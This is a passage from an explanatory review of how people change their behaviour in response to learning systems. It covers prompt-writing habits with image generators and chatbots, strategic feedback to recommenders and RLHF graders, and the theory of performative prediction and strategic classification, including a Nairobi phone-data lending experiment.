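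The split between model and prompts depends on which we change first. If we change the prompts first, they contribute 0.0020, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the model contributes 0.0144, or 88 per cent of the gain. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the new prompts helped only when the model could make use of them. The 51 per cent is the share of the gain a company would get if it upgraded the model and everyone went on writing prompts as before.

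People using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24 per cent longer. The share of nouns and adjectives was almost the same, which suggests they were adding description, not padding. They were also more likely to keep a prompt and refine it. Nobody knew which model they had, so they must have been responding to the pictures they got.

GPT-4's hidden rewriting of people's requests removed 58 per cent of the newer model's benefit, because it often added unwanted details or subtly changed what they had asked for. Rewriting also made the results worse for Zhang and Yu's customer messages.

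Replay works here because researchers can rerun a prompt exactly as written and the image generator kept no memory of earlier attempts. It would be harder with a long chatbot conversation, where a different model would give different answers and the person's next message might no longer make sense. It would not work at all for the drivers in the previous section, since nobody can rerun a month of someone's driving in a different car.

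### Does phrasing change with experience?

*How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 English prompts to ChatGPT from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from conversations that users had chosen to share publicly. The share of requests with a polite phrase or a greeting fell from 16.2 to 10.9 per cent. Among prompts that asked for a task, the share that named the action fell from 62.9 to 48.0 per cent. Someone who would once have written "translate this to English" might now write only "to English", or paste in the text with no instruction. Part of this change arose because more of the 2025 prompts came from the middle of a conversation, where the context is already clear. Among opening prompts alone, the share still fell from 67.6 to 55.4 per cent.

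Šekrst and Karlić suggest that people now expect the system to work out more for itself, but they acknowledge that they can't tell whether existing users changed how they write or new users write differently.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) separated changes in how individuals write to a chatbot from changes in who uses it, by following about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. Individual users' sentences got 6 to 10 per cent longer as they gained experience. The change across all users was about three times as large, mainly because people who joined later wrote differently from the start. The differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large, and they too were present early on.

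Anthropic found that people with older accounts went back and forth with Claude more and were less likely to hand over a whole task in one instruction. But when Hicke and Tomlinson followed the same people over time, the share of conversations in which they completed their task rose by at most 2 per cent. This makes it less likely that practice explains most of the gap Anthropic found between older and newer accounts, although the AI model that judged completion in Hicke and Tomlinson's study often disagreed with human judges.

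Individual users seem to do most of their adapting very early. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied 7,955 WildChat users and separated what people asked for from how they asked. Regular users kept making new kinds of request, about two for every three conversations, but within about five conversations they had settled on two to four ways of phrasing them. Those who wrote "please" in their first five conversations used it in 29 per cent of later ones, compared with 2.5 per cent for everyone else. Different users settled on different habits rather than converging on a single expert style.

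People may change these habits when they switch to a new model. When 246 people moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their first requests to GPT-4 differed more from their recent GPT-3.5 requests than those recent requests had differed from each other. But these people had chosen to try GPT-4, so they may have already wanted to experiment.

Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat's users resemble the heaviest Copilot users, so the two WildChat studies may not describe the average person.

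People adapted much more in 22 minutes with an image generator than in six months with Copilot, probably because the image experiment gave them a target to compare each result with and a bonus for doing well. In everyday use, as Zhu and colleagues point out, a clumsy prompt often gets an acceptable answer, so people have little reason to try another prompt.

### What can a system learn from someone's wording?

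In the image experiment, the researchers set the targets, which were the same for every model. DALL-E 3 users wrote longer descriptions because they had found that detail improved their results. A static learner that treated a long description as a sign of caring about detail would wrongly infer that these users cared more about it.

Terse messages are just as easy to misread. Zhang and Yu found that messages to chatbots were less polite but no less informative and no more emotional. This suggests that a blunt message doesn't mean the customer is annoyed or uninterested, though a model trained on conversations between people might interpret it that way. Similarly, a person who drops their dialect to dictate a text message has not changed what they want to say.

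People's wording reveals some things about them even when they aren't choosing it to influence what a system learns. Zhu and colleagues found that people phrased requests for emotional support very differently from their other requests, more so than for any other kind of task. A sudden change in someone's usual phrasing may therefore be a useful clue to what they need. To detect it, a chatbot would have to compare the message with that person's earlier messages to the same model, not with how people write to each other.

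## Do people act differently when they know a system is learning from them?

Most of the people in the earlier experiments adapted to get something from a machine straight away, such as a shorter bar, a closer picture or a correctly recognised word. People who know that a system is learning from them also have a reason to influence what it learns. For example, a listener might skip a children's song they enjoy to keep the music service from playing more children's songs. A static learner, which doesn't account for this, would infer that the listener dislikes the song.

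### Clicking for now and clicking for later

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, describe two kinds of user. A naive user responds to each recommendation in whatever way is most enjoyable at the time. A strategic user also considers how the response will affect later recommendations. Suppose z is the item on offer, b is a possible response, such as watching or clicking "like", and U is the user's enjoyment. In simplified form, the two users choose the b that maximises:

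- naive: U(z, b)
- strategic: U(z, b) + expected enjoyment of later recommendations, given b

The added term depends on the user's possibly mistaken beliefs about how the algorithm works and on how many more recommendations the user expects.

Their example is someone who would enjoy a cat video but believes that watching it will fill the feed with cats. Suppose, using invented numbers, that watching the video is worth 1 and ignoring it is worth 0. Later videos are worth 0.5 each if the person ignores this one, and 0.3 each if they watch it and get only cats. With two videos to come, watching totals 1.6 and ignoring totals 1.0, so the person watches. With ten to come, the totals are 4 and 5, so the person ignores a video they would have enjoyed. If they thought the algorithm counted only likes, they could watch the video without clicking "like".

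A naive user would behave the same way whatever they believed about the algorithm and however long they planned to use it. Researchers can therefore look for strategic behaviour by changing those beliefs and plans while keeping the recommendations the same.

### Ten minutes with a music player

Cen and colleagues built a music player, recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657 of them. Each person had two five-minute sessions in which they could like, dislike, skip or replay songs. The player always chose songs at random, so any differences between groups had to come from what the researchers had told them.

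Half the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the other half thought the study was about what the general population likes. Before the second session, the researchers also told some people that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. They told the rest nothing about how the algorithm worked.

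People who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes on average, skipped 3.0 more songs within five seconds and made 6.9 more clicks on the player's other controls. They also spent roughly a fifth less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to provide more feedback. Those who thought the algorithm focused on likes rated 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who thought it focused on listening time. The latter group varied their listening times more, as if to exaggerate their preferences, but this difference was not quite statistically significant.

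Participants might simply have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this:

- Each person saw only one description of the study's purpose, and it did not say which actions mattered.
- People changed actions that nobody had mentioned. For example, those told about listening time gave 3.0 fewer likes and dislikes than those told nothing.
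- Younger and older people responded differently. Among people who expected recommendations, the rise in fast skips was 5.6 for those under 35 and 1.3 for older people.

These arguments make it unlikely that obedience explains everything, but they don't rule out a general wish to help. Someone who hears that researchers are testing a music-discovery algorithm may give it plenty of feedback out of politeness. The strategic model also predicts that telling people what information the algorithm used would matter more to those who expected recommendations, since only they had something to gain, but the researchers found no significant sign of this. They suggest that people brought habits from services such as Spotify, which would mean that some of the behaviour that looks planned is habitual.

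In a survey afterwards, about 47 per cent of participants described trying to influence the algorithms they use in daily life. ChatGPT sorted the answers ten times to produce that figure, and its results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated so that they would get more punk, explaining that "sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm". Others kept several accounts or used private browsing to keep stray clicks from affecting their recommendations.

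Many of these users wanted the system to be right about them, unlike loan applicants who adjust their details to get a favourable decision, a problem known as strategic classification. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) shows mathematically that strategic users can help a company by making a fixed algorithm work better, provided their interests and the company's are close enough. But the same data can mislead the company when it designs a different algorithm, because people chose their clicks to suit the old one. Switching to a signal that people don't know about, such as scrolling speed, works only until they find out. The paper recommends giving people less reason to act strategically, for instance by offering a choice of algorithms or a direct way to give feedback, which would have let the person who hated the Blink-182 song ask for punk.

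### Turning down money to train an AI

The listeners could expect better recommendations in return for their effort. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, found that people also change their behaviour when they won't benefit from what the system learns. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Across five experiments, people who believed their choices would train an AI to make proposals were more likely to reject unfair offers than people who had not been told this. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), an account from the researchers' university, WashU.

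*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) describes two such experiments. Each person accepted or rejected 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, and the researchers counted offers of $3 or less as unfair. In the first experiment, 110 people expected to meet the AI they were training in a later session. They accepted fewer unfair offers than the 103 people in the control group, a gap of about 0.36 standard deviations when calculated from the test statistics. In the second, the gap was about 0.6 standard deviations for people who expected to meet the AI and 0.7 for those who were told that only others would. The difference between these two groups was not significant. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, reports similar results when nobody in the study would meet the AI.

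Participants lost very little money by rejecting an offer. They received 5 per cent of the proceeds of one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen and nothing otherwise. People might behave differently with a month's rent at stake. Unlike the control group, the training groups also saw a webcam icon on every round as a reminder, so some people may have rejected unfair offers because they felt watched. A control group that saw the icon but was not told about training would help to separate the effect of feeling watched from the effect of knowing about the training.

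The change persisted. In the 2024 study, the researchers invited people to play again and told them their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had previously trained one kept behaving as they had during training. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a habit, though people may also have wanted to be consistent, or have come to care more about fairness. A company that stopped training and then collected "natural" behaviour from the same people would therefore still get the altered behaviour, much as some drivers kept taking long glances away from the road after their lane-keeping assistance was off.

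It is less clear that people were trying to teach the AI anything. Kool told WashU that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences and "could just be taking the easy way out" by following their natural dislike of unfair offers. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, a follow-up by Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), also suggests that the rejections are more intuitive than deliberate. If so, the strategic model would be the wrong correction for these data, because it assumes that people work out the consequences of their choices.

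### Why the same action can earn praise and then criticism

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan et al., 2017) found that people judge an artificial learner's performance against how well it did before. In the experiment, people trained a virtual dog whose behaviour the researchers had scripted. The trainers tended to approve of a middling performance if the dog had done worse before, and to disapprove of the same performance if it had done better. Similarly, a parent might praise a toddler for getting the spoon near the mouth but would not praise a ten-year-old for it.

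The researchers propose that feedback tracks what reinforcement learning calls the advantage of an action:

feedback ≈ value of the action − average value of what the learner currently does in that situation

Suppose a person values an action at 5 and gives feedback by comparing it with the learner's usual behaviour. When that behaviour is worth 2, the person gives the action +3. Once the learner has improved and its usual behaviour is worth 8, the person gives the same action −3. A static learner that treats feedback as a direct measure of reward would infer that the person had first liked the action and then turned against it, even though the person valued it at 5 throughout.

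Their algorithm, COACH, avoids this by using feedback only to adjust the learner's current policy, so a +3 means "do this more often than you do now". This is one of the easier kinds of adaptation to correct for, because engineers can record the learner's policy when each piece of feedback arrives.

### Is the person teaching or just doing the task?

Demonstrations raise a similar problem. Suppose a person wants a robot to keep off a rug. When they are crossing the room themselves, they take the shortest route around it. When they are teaching the robot, they may walk right up to the rug and follow its edge to make the boundary obvious. If the robot mistakes this lesson for an ordinary walk, it will probably still infer that the rug is off limits, but it may also infer that the person doesn't mind a longer route. It may also mistake an ordinary walk for a lesson and infer a rule the person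 didn't intend, such as always passing to the left of the table.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, worked out which mistake is worse when the person and the robot want the same result. They assume that a teacher chooses the demonstration that works best for a robot expecting ordinary behaviour. The four combinations then have a fixed order, from worst to best:

1. The person acts normally and the robot expects teaching.
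2. The person acts normally and the robot expects that. This is at least as good as the combination above, because the robot is making the best use of ordinary behaviour.
3. The person teaches and the robot expects ordinary behaviour. The result can only improve, because the person has chosen the demonstration to suit this robot.
4. The person teaches and the robot expects teaching, so it makes the best use of the lesson.

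A robot that can't tell whether a person is teaching it or behaving ordinarily is safer assuming ordinary behaviour. Cooperative models of teaching and learning assume that the person is teaching, so they risk misreading the demonstrations if the person isn't. When Milli and Dragan used demonstrations from real people, the robot that expected ordinary behaviour did better even when people had been asked to teach, evidently because real teachers don't teach quite as the model assumes.

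### Graders who change their criteria

Unlike the dog's trainers, who knew what they wanted the dog to do, people who grade a chatbot's answers often have to work out what they want as they go. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) studied nine practitioners who were grading a language model's outputs to build automatic checks that would agree with their grades. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also changed their criteria, which the researchers call criteria drift. Some criteria depended on which outputs a person had happened to see.

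Nine people are enough to show that standards can shift during grading, but not how common this is. A person's first fifty grades may follow a different standard from their last fifty, and a system that learns from all of them together will then match neither standard. Much of this shift is probably people discovering what they want rather than coming to want something else. For example, someone who has never seen a summary with an invented quotation has had no reason to write a rule against invented quotations. The grades alone would not show which had happened, but asking people to regrade some early outputs would at least show whether their standards had changed.

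### Changing people's answers to fit the model

The usual response to all this is to build a better model of how people give feedback. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried the opposite. They kept the model and changed how people answered. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

Participants compared pairs of short clips of a car driving on a grid. The car normally loses a point for each move, gains one for a coin and gains 50 for reaching the destination. The researchers mainly considered two models of how people choose between clips. In the partial return model, people prefer the clip in which the car earns more points. In the regret model, they prefer the clip with better decisions, where the car loses fewer of the points it could still have earned.

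The partial-return and regret models can predict opposite choices, so a learner that assumes the wrong one can badly misinterpret a person's answer. Suppose the car starts six moves from its destination. In clip A it drives three moves away and picks up a coin, for a total of −2. In clip B it drives three moves closer, for a total of −3. Clip A has the higher partial return, so with β = 1 the Boltzmann formula predicts that people will choose it 73 per cent of the time. But clip A also leaves the car six moves further from the destination than clip B. Its regret is 5 points, compared with zero for clip B, so the regret model predicts that people will choose clip B more than 99 per cent of the time.

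The researchers tried three ways of bringing people's answers closer to a chosen model. They showed people each clip's partial return or regret beside the clip, trained them to calculate one of these, or changed the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To target partial return, they instead asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and to target regret, they asked which path reflected "better decision-making". The table shows whether answers moved significantly closer to the intended model.

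| Change | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the figure for each clip | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people in the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people in a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed the question | 9 | Yes | No |

Displaying the figures worked, but it requires already knowing the person's reward function, so it is only a proof of concept. Training on regret did not carry over to a new game, perhaps because it tired people out or because their answers were already close to the regret model. In a further test, where the car could enter tunnels that led to random places, neither new question moved answers significantly towards its intended model, and one moved them significantly towards a different one.

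The evidence for training and rewording is weaker than the table suggests. The tests compared individual answers, but each person gave about 50, so there were far fewer independent data points than answers. In the question experiment, the researchers also excluded 33 of 60 participants for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. In the same-game training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group but 1 of 11 from the group trained on regret, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

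In most cases, the learner got better reward functions from the influenced answers, judged by how well a car that followed them would score. This supports the approach, in which everyone uses the same rule to turn what they want into an answer and the learner knows that rule. The music experiment was similar in that people used likes more after being told that likes mattered.

People may change their answers to suit a model, which makes the model more accurate without bringing the learner any closer to what they want. In one result from the same game, people trained on partial return gave answers much closer to that model, but the reward functions learned from those answers did worse than the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a weakness of the model. If two clips both last three moves, adding 2 points to the reward for every move raises both totals by 6 and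 leaves the comparison unchanged. But a car that used to lose a point for each move now earns one, so it can keep raising its total by never arriving.

The researchers in these experiments had taught everyone the scoring, so they could check what the learner inferred against the right answer. Nobody can do that for a person's own values. If a company asked users which chatbot answer had the better immediate outcome, their choices might fit a partial return model very well, making the data look cleaner, but leave out the later consequences they also cared about. The ultimatum-game results are another reason for caution, because people who had learned to answer in a certain way for a machine kept doing so after the reason had gone.

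Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting answers under several models, because each captures something different. For example, partial return shows that winning a lottery is better than losing, while regret shows that buying the ticket was a poor decision. The same data could also reveal errors in the models. If a person's answers to two questions imply different reward functions, at least one model is wrong about how that person answers.

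## What happens when a model is retrained on people who respond to it?

If people respond to each retrained model as they did to the first, engineers have to keep retraining. This cycle may settle or go on indefinitely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which it settles.

A prediction is "performative" if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank predicts that a customer may not repay a loan and charges a higher interest rate, which makes the customer more likely to default. A prediction can also make itself wrong, as when a navigation app predicts that a road will be clear and sends everyone down it, so the road fills up.

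The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an influential economic forecast would change the economy and so make itself wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a published forecast can still come true. Suppose a newspaper predicts a candidate's share of the vote, and some voters react to the prediction. We can plot the actual share against the predicted share, each from 0 to 100 per cent. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal, where the two shares are equal. This proves that a correct forecast exists, but it doesn't give the newspaper a way to find it.

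### How does a model change its own data?

Perdomo and colleagues represent people's response with a distribution map, D. If θ (theta) stands for a model's settings, D(θ) is the data that people generate once that model is in use. A loss function gives a penalty for each bad prediction, and Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of model θ on data D. They then define three things:

- The performative risk of a model is Risk(θ, D(θ)), its average loss on the data it gives rise to.
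- A stable model has the lowest loss of any model on its own data, so retraining on those data gives the same model again.
- An optimal model has the lowest performative risk of any model.

We check whether a model is stable by holding the data fixed and looking for a better model, but to check whether it is optimal, we have to let the data change with each model we consider.

An invented example shows the difference. A video service predicts how many minutes a day a viewer will spend on cooking videos, and it puts more of them on the home page when the prediction is higher. If it predicts t minutes, the viewer watches 10 + 0.5t minutes on average. The service's loss is half the squared error plus half of t², where the second part represents the space that cooking videos take up on the home page. (The figures below leave out day-to-day variation in viewing, which adds the same amount to every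 loss.)

If the viewer watches m minutes on average, the loss is ½(m − t)² + ½t², which is lowest when t is half of m. The service starts by predicting zero and retrains after each round.

| Prediction in use | Average minutes watched | Prediction after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| 6.25 | 13.13 | 6.56 |
| 6.56 | 13.28 | 6.64 |

The predictions settle at 6.67, and the viewer watches 13.33 minutes. The prediction is half the true figure because the loss penalises high predictions, but it is stable, since retraining would give 6.67 again.

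Now suppose the viewer responds more strongly and watches 10 + 2.5t minutes. Retraining then gives predictions of 5, 11.25, 19.06 and 28.83, which keep growing. The length of the day limits how much a real viewer can watch, but the predictions would not settle before reaching that limit.

### Why does retraining settle?

The main theorem compares three numbers. Sensitivity, ε (epsilon), is the furthest the data can move when the model changes by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure this with the earth mover's distance, which is how far the data points must move, on average, to turn one dataset into the other. Smoothness, β, is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the data move by one unit. (This β is unrelated to the one in the Boltzmann choice model.) Strong convexity, γ (gamma), is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards as the model moves away from the best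 fit.

Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

To see why, take two versions of the model that are a distance d apart and retrain each on its own data:

1. The two sets of data are at most εd apart, by the definition of sensitivity.
2. This difference in the data changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd.
3. A change in slope moves the lowest point of the loss, and the more sharply the loss curves, the less it moves. The two retrained models are therefore at most βεd/γ apart.

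If εβ/γ is less than 1, each round of retraining brings any two versions of the model closer together, so they all converge on the same point, where retraining changes nothing.

In the video example, ε is 0.5, β is 1 and γ is 2, so each round should cut the distance to the stable prediction to a quarter, and it does, from 6.67 to 1.67 to 0.42. When the viewer responds at a rate of 2.5, each round multiplies the distance by 1.25 instead. A stable prediction still exists, at −20, but retraining moves away from it. Retraining converges only at rates below γ/β, which is 2 here. This threshold comes from the version of the theorem in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey. The original theorem defines smoothness more strictly and would guarantee convergence here only for rates below 1.

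Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the theorem's conditions does not hold. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below a half and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between predicting 0 and predicting 1 forever, and no stable model exists. In Simon's picture, the curve has a break where it jumps from above the diagonal to below it without touching it.

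### Why can the best model look worse in the data?

The service would do better if it predicted 4. The viewer would then watch 12 minutes and the loss would be 40, compared with 44.4 at the stable prediction. Retraining doesn't find this prediction because it uses data from the stable point, where the viewer watches 13.33 minutes. On that data, a prediction of 4 has a loss of 51.6.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide performative risk into two parts to explain such cases. The first is the model's loss on current data, which a company reduces by learning. The second is the change in loss once people respond to the new model, which a company can reduce by steering people. Going from 6.67 to 4 raises the first part by 7.1 but lowers the second by 11.6. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because nothing in the data contradicts the model.

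Steering can also make people easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction. We can adapt it, with invented numbers, to a service that predicts whether comedy fans will choose a comedy. If it predicts 50 per cent, they choose one 70 per cent of the time, and each further 10 points in the prediction raises the true figure by 2 points. Other viewers respond in the same way to predictions that they will not choose a comedy. The stable prediction for fans is 75 per cent, because they then choose a comedy 75 per cent of the time. The optimal prediction, which has the lowest average squared error, is 83 per cent, although fans then choose a comedy only 77 per cent of the time. Exaggerating in this way reduces the error slightly, from 0.188 to 0.183, because it makes fans' choices closer to certain and so easier to predict.

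Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close when people respond weakly and the loss function is sharply curved. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can be far from optimal, and give conditions under which a company can search for the optimal one efficiently. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the search is usually much harder without such conditions, because the company has to know how people would respond to every model it might use.

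### What if people respond to get a better decision?

The viewers in these examples weren't trying to influence the prediction, but loan applicants have a reason to. In 2016 the computer scientist Moritz Hardt and colleagues published a model of this situation, which they called strategic classification. In the model, an institution announces a rule for accepting people, and each person then changes what the institution can observe about them if the benefit of acceptance outweighs the burden of the change.

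Suppose a lender wants to accept people whose true score is at least 1. Acceptance is worth 1 to each applicant, and raising their score costs them 2 per unit, so nobody will raise it by more than 0.5. If the pass mark is 1, everyone with a true score of at least 0.5 passes. Raising the mark to 1.5 restores the intended cut-off, because only people with a true score of at least 1 will reach it. But qualified people with true scores below 1.5, who could pass the old mark without spending anything, now have to spend to pass, and someone at exactly 1 spends as much as acceptance is worth.

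A lender that simply retrains may never raise its mark to 1.5. Suppose true scores are evenly spread, the lender finds out later who was qualified, and it treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. With the mark at 1, everyone from 0.5 to 1 moves up to exactly 1. The lender sees that people at the mark are mostly unqualified, so it raises the mark slightly. People move up again, and this continues until the mark reaches 1.25. Everyone from 0.75 to 1.25 is then at the mark, and half of them are qualified. Rejecting them all would cause as many mistakes as accepting them, so the lender has no reason to raise the mark further. The mark therefore stays at 1.25, even though raising it to 1.5 would keep out everyone who is unqualified.

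Perdomo and colleagues show that strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction. The optimal model is the Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the institution chooses its model first and the applicants respond. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, report Hardt and colleagues' finding that in general no known algorithm can find a nearly optimal model in a reasonable time, but that an efficient one exists for certain kinds of cost functions.

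Raising the mark works in this example only because everyone faces the same cost. If some people pay 1 per unit and others pay 4, the first group can raise their scores by 1 and the second by only 0.25. With a mark of 1.5, the lender could then accept an unqualified person from the first group who starts at 0.6 and reject a qualified person from the second who starts at 1.2, because the unqualified person can raise their score further.

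### Is the person gaming the rule or improving?

In the cases so far, people have raised their scores without becoming more qualified, which is called gaming. People can also raise a score by improving, as when a student learns a subject by studying for an exam. An earlier version of the same study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), notes that an exam may be good precisely because it makes students study, and that its model doesn't cover such cases. Perdomo and colleagues also leave out improvement in their simulation of credit scoring, where applicants change their financial records but not their chance of default.

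Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a family who learn that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success, and so buy more books. This is gaming if the books stay on the shelf, but it may be improvement if the student reads them. The number of books is the same either way, so only students' later results distinguish the two. Students with a given number of books do worse than such students used to if families are gaming the model, and about as well as before if the improvement is real.

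The drivers who learned to nudge the steering wheel were gaming the attention alerts, while the one who kept a longer gap to avoid the collision warning had become safer. An institution that treats every response as gaming will make its rule harder to satisfy, which also penalises people who have improved. Lenders have the further problem that they see repayments only from the people they accepted, so they don't find out whether someone they turned down had become able to repay.

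### Gaming an app in Nairobi

People game such rules in practice. Björkegren and colleagues cite research showing that after a census added a question about flat-screen televisions, people under-reported owning one by 16 per cent in a later survey. They also recount a press report about a lender that used phone records to decide on loans. According to the report, a fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out the lender's rules and took $30,000 in a day.

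Their own experiment tested whether a company can anticipate gaming instead of waiting for it and retraining. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, such as when they called and texted, but not what they said. The app offered each person a randomly chosen reward every week, and the experiment used three kinds:

- a fixed payment that did not depend on how the person used the phone
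- a payment for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call
- up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed that the person was, for example, a high earner

The first kind showed how people normally used their phones, and the second showed how easily they could change each behaviour. Texts were about 49 times as responsive to payment as the number of people called during working hours.

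The researchers assumed that the cost of changing a behaviour rises with the square of the change. A person should then change it by b/c, where b is the reward for each action and c measures how costly the behaviour is to change. By their estimates, a reward of one cent per text would produce about 29 more texts a week, while one cent per outgoing call would produce about two more calls.

A standard method chooses the rule that best predicts income from people's usual behaviour, x. The researchers' adjusted method chooses the rule that would predict best if people's behaviour were x + b/c, where b depends on the rule. The standard rule for income paid more for each call made and each text received, and less for each text sent. The adjusted rule kept most of the weight on calls, cut the weight on texts sent by about three quarters, and replaced texts received with evening texts, which are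 harder to manipulate.

In the final stage, some people knew only what the app was meant to guess, while others saw the rule itself and had a calculator that showed what they would earn. In one example from the later appendix, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), the payment went up by 5 shillings for every 10 calls made and down by 1 shilling for every 10 texts sent.

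The table gives the typical error in payments (the root mean squared error), averaged over income, intelligence-test performance and six other characteristics.

| | Standard rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Usual behaviour, no reward for changing it | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward offered, rule secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward offered, rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The adjusted rule did slightly worse than the standard rule when people had no reason to change their behaviour. Once people knew the rule, the adjusted rule's error was 11 per cent smaller, a statistically significant difference. For income alone, the difference was not significant. Björkegren and colleagues calculate that disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23 per cent, and that disclosing the adjusted rule instead would have left the error only 9.3 per cent above that of the secret standard rule. The adjusted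 rule's error was about 11 per cent higher when disclosed than when secret.

People needed to know the rule to game it. When they knew it, about 75 per cent of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction that paid more, though most were too imprecise to be individually significant. When they knew only what the app was meant to guess, 39 per cent of the changes were in that direction. People told to look like high earners made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, although these changes could be due to chance.

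The experiment is good evidence that allowing for gaming in advance can work, but the model was much less accurate about how much people would change their behaviour. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rule, but the actual error was $4.64. For the adjusted rule, it predicted $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. An adjusted rule relies less on behaviours that are easy to change, so it may also lose less accuracy when the researchers misjudge how much people will change them.

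Phone use was also a poor predictor of income to begin with, explaining less than 3 per cent of the variation. The rules used at most three behaviours each. According to the 2020 version, when participants joined, the researchers discussed with them how to change their behaviour, which may have made gaming more common than among ordinary borrowers. Making more calls for a week does not make anyone a high earner, so the experiment could measure gaming but not improvement.

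The researchers simulated repeated retraining using the costs they had estimated, rather than testing it on real people. The retrained rule came close to the adjusted rule after about four rounds and then got worse. For intelligence, it ended up worse than with no retraining. In another simulation, with invented costs, retraining alternated between two rules. Each had an average squared error below 2 on the data it was trained on, but more than 1,000 once people responded to it. The adjusted rule's error was about 7 in both cases. A company that judged its rules only by the training data would have thought they were working well after every round.

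### What if people remember earlier models?

The basic theory assumes that people respond to each model as if it were the first they had encountered. Using the same model twice should therefore produce the same data, whatever other models were used in between. This isn't true of people who keep habits they formed with an earlier system, like the drivers who had used lane-keeping assistance.

Researchers have extended the theory to allow for memory. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) uses a "stateful" version, in which the next data depend on both the new model and the current data. If the viewer in the video example moves only halfway towards the new average in each round, retraining from zero still settles at 6.67 but takes longer.

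Memory matters more when the service tests something new. Suppose it has settled on a prediction of 6.67 and tries the optimal prediction of 4 for one round. Because the viewer still partly remembers the old model, viewing time falls from 13.33 to 12.67 minutes rather than to 12. The loss rises from 44.4 to 45.6, so the service would probably abandon the better prediction, although a second round would have lowered the loss to 42.7. The viewer in this example eventually forgets the old model completely, but people with long-standing habits may not.

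*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems via Causal Domain Shift* (2024) points out another gap in the original theory, which compares one deployed model with another but has no case in which no model is deployed. The theory therefore can't define the effect of introducing a model, and we need to know that effect to say how far a human model has drifted since deployment. The distribution map also describes a population as a whole, so it doesn't separate changes in individuals from changes in the mix of users.

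### Who knows how people will respond?

The theorem on retraining doesn't require engineers to know the distribution map, but they need to know something about it to tell whether the theorem applies. Kehrenberg and colleagues classify methods by how much knowledge of the map they require. A company that can simulate people's responses accurately can find a nearly optimal model without trying any on real people, but few companies can do this. Björkegren and colleagues ran weeks of paid experiments to estimate how hard it is for people to change a few dozen phone habits, and even then greatly overestimated the damage gaming would do to the standard rule.

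They also tried a cheaper method, asking 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to each reward. The guesses correlated at 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, rules that used these guesses did much better than the standard rule for one of two characteristics and very slightly worse for the other. So a rough idea of how people will respond can be better than assuming they won't respond.

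There is far more theory than field evidence. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, reviewed 84 works and concluded that practitioners still had no simple way to judge how serious the problem is in a given case. They propose a chart for this, based on how strongly a model influences people and how much harm it could do. Björkegren and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had used a rule of this kind on real people and measured how well it worked.

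### Can a prediction be accurate and still be bad?

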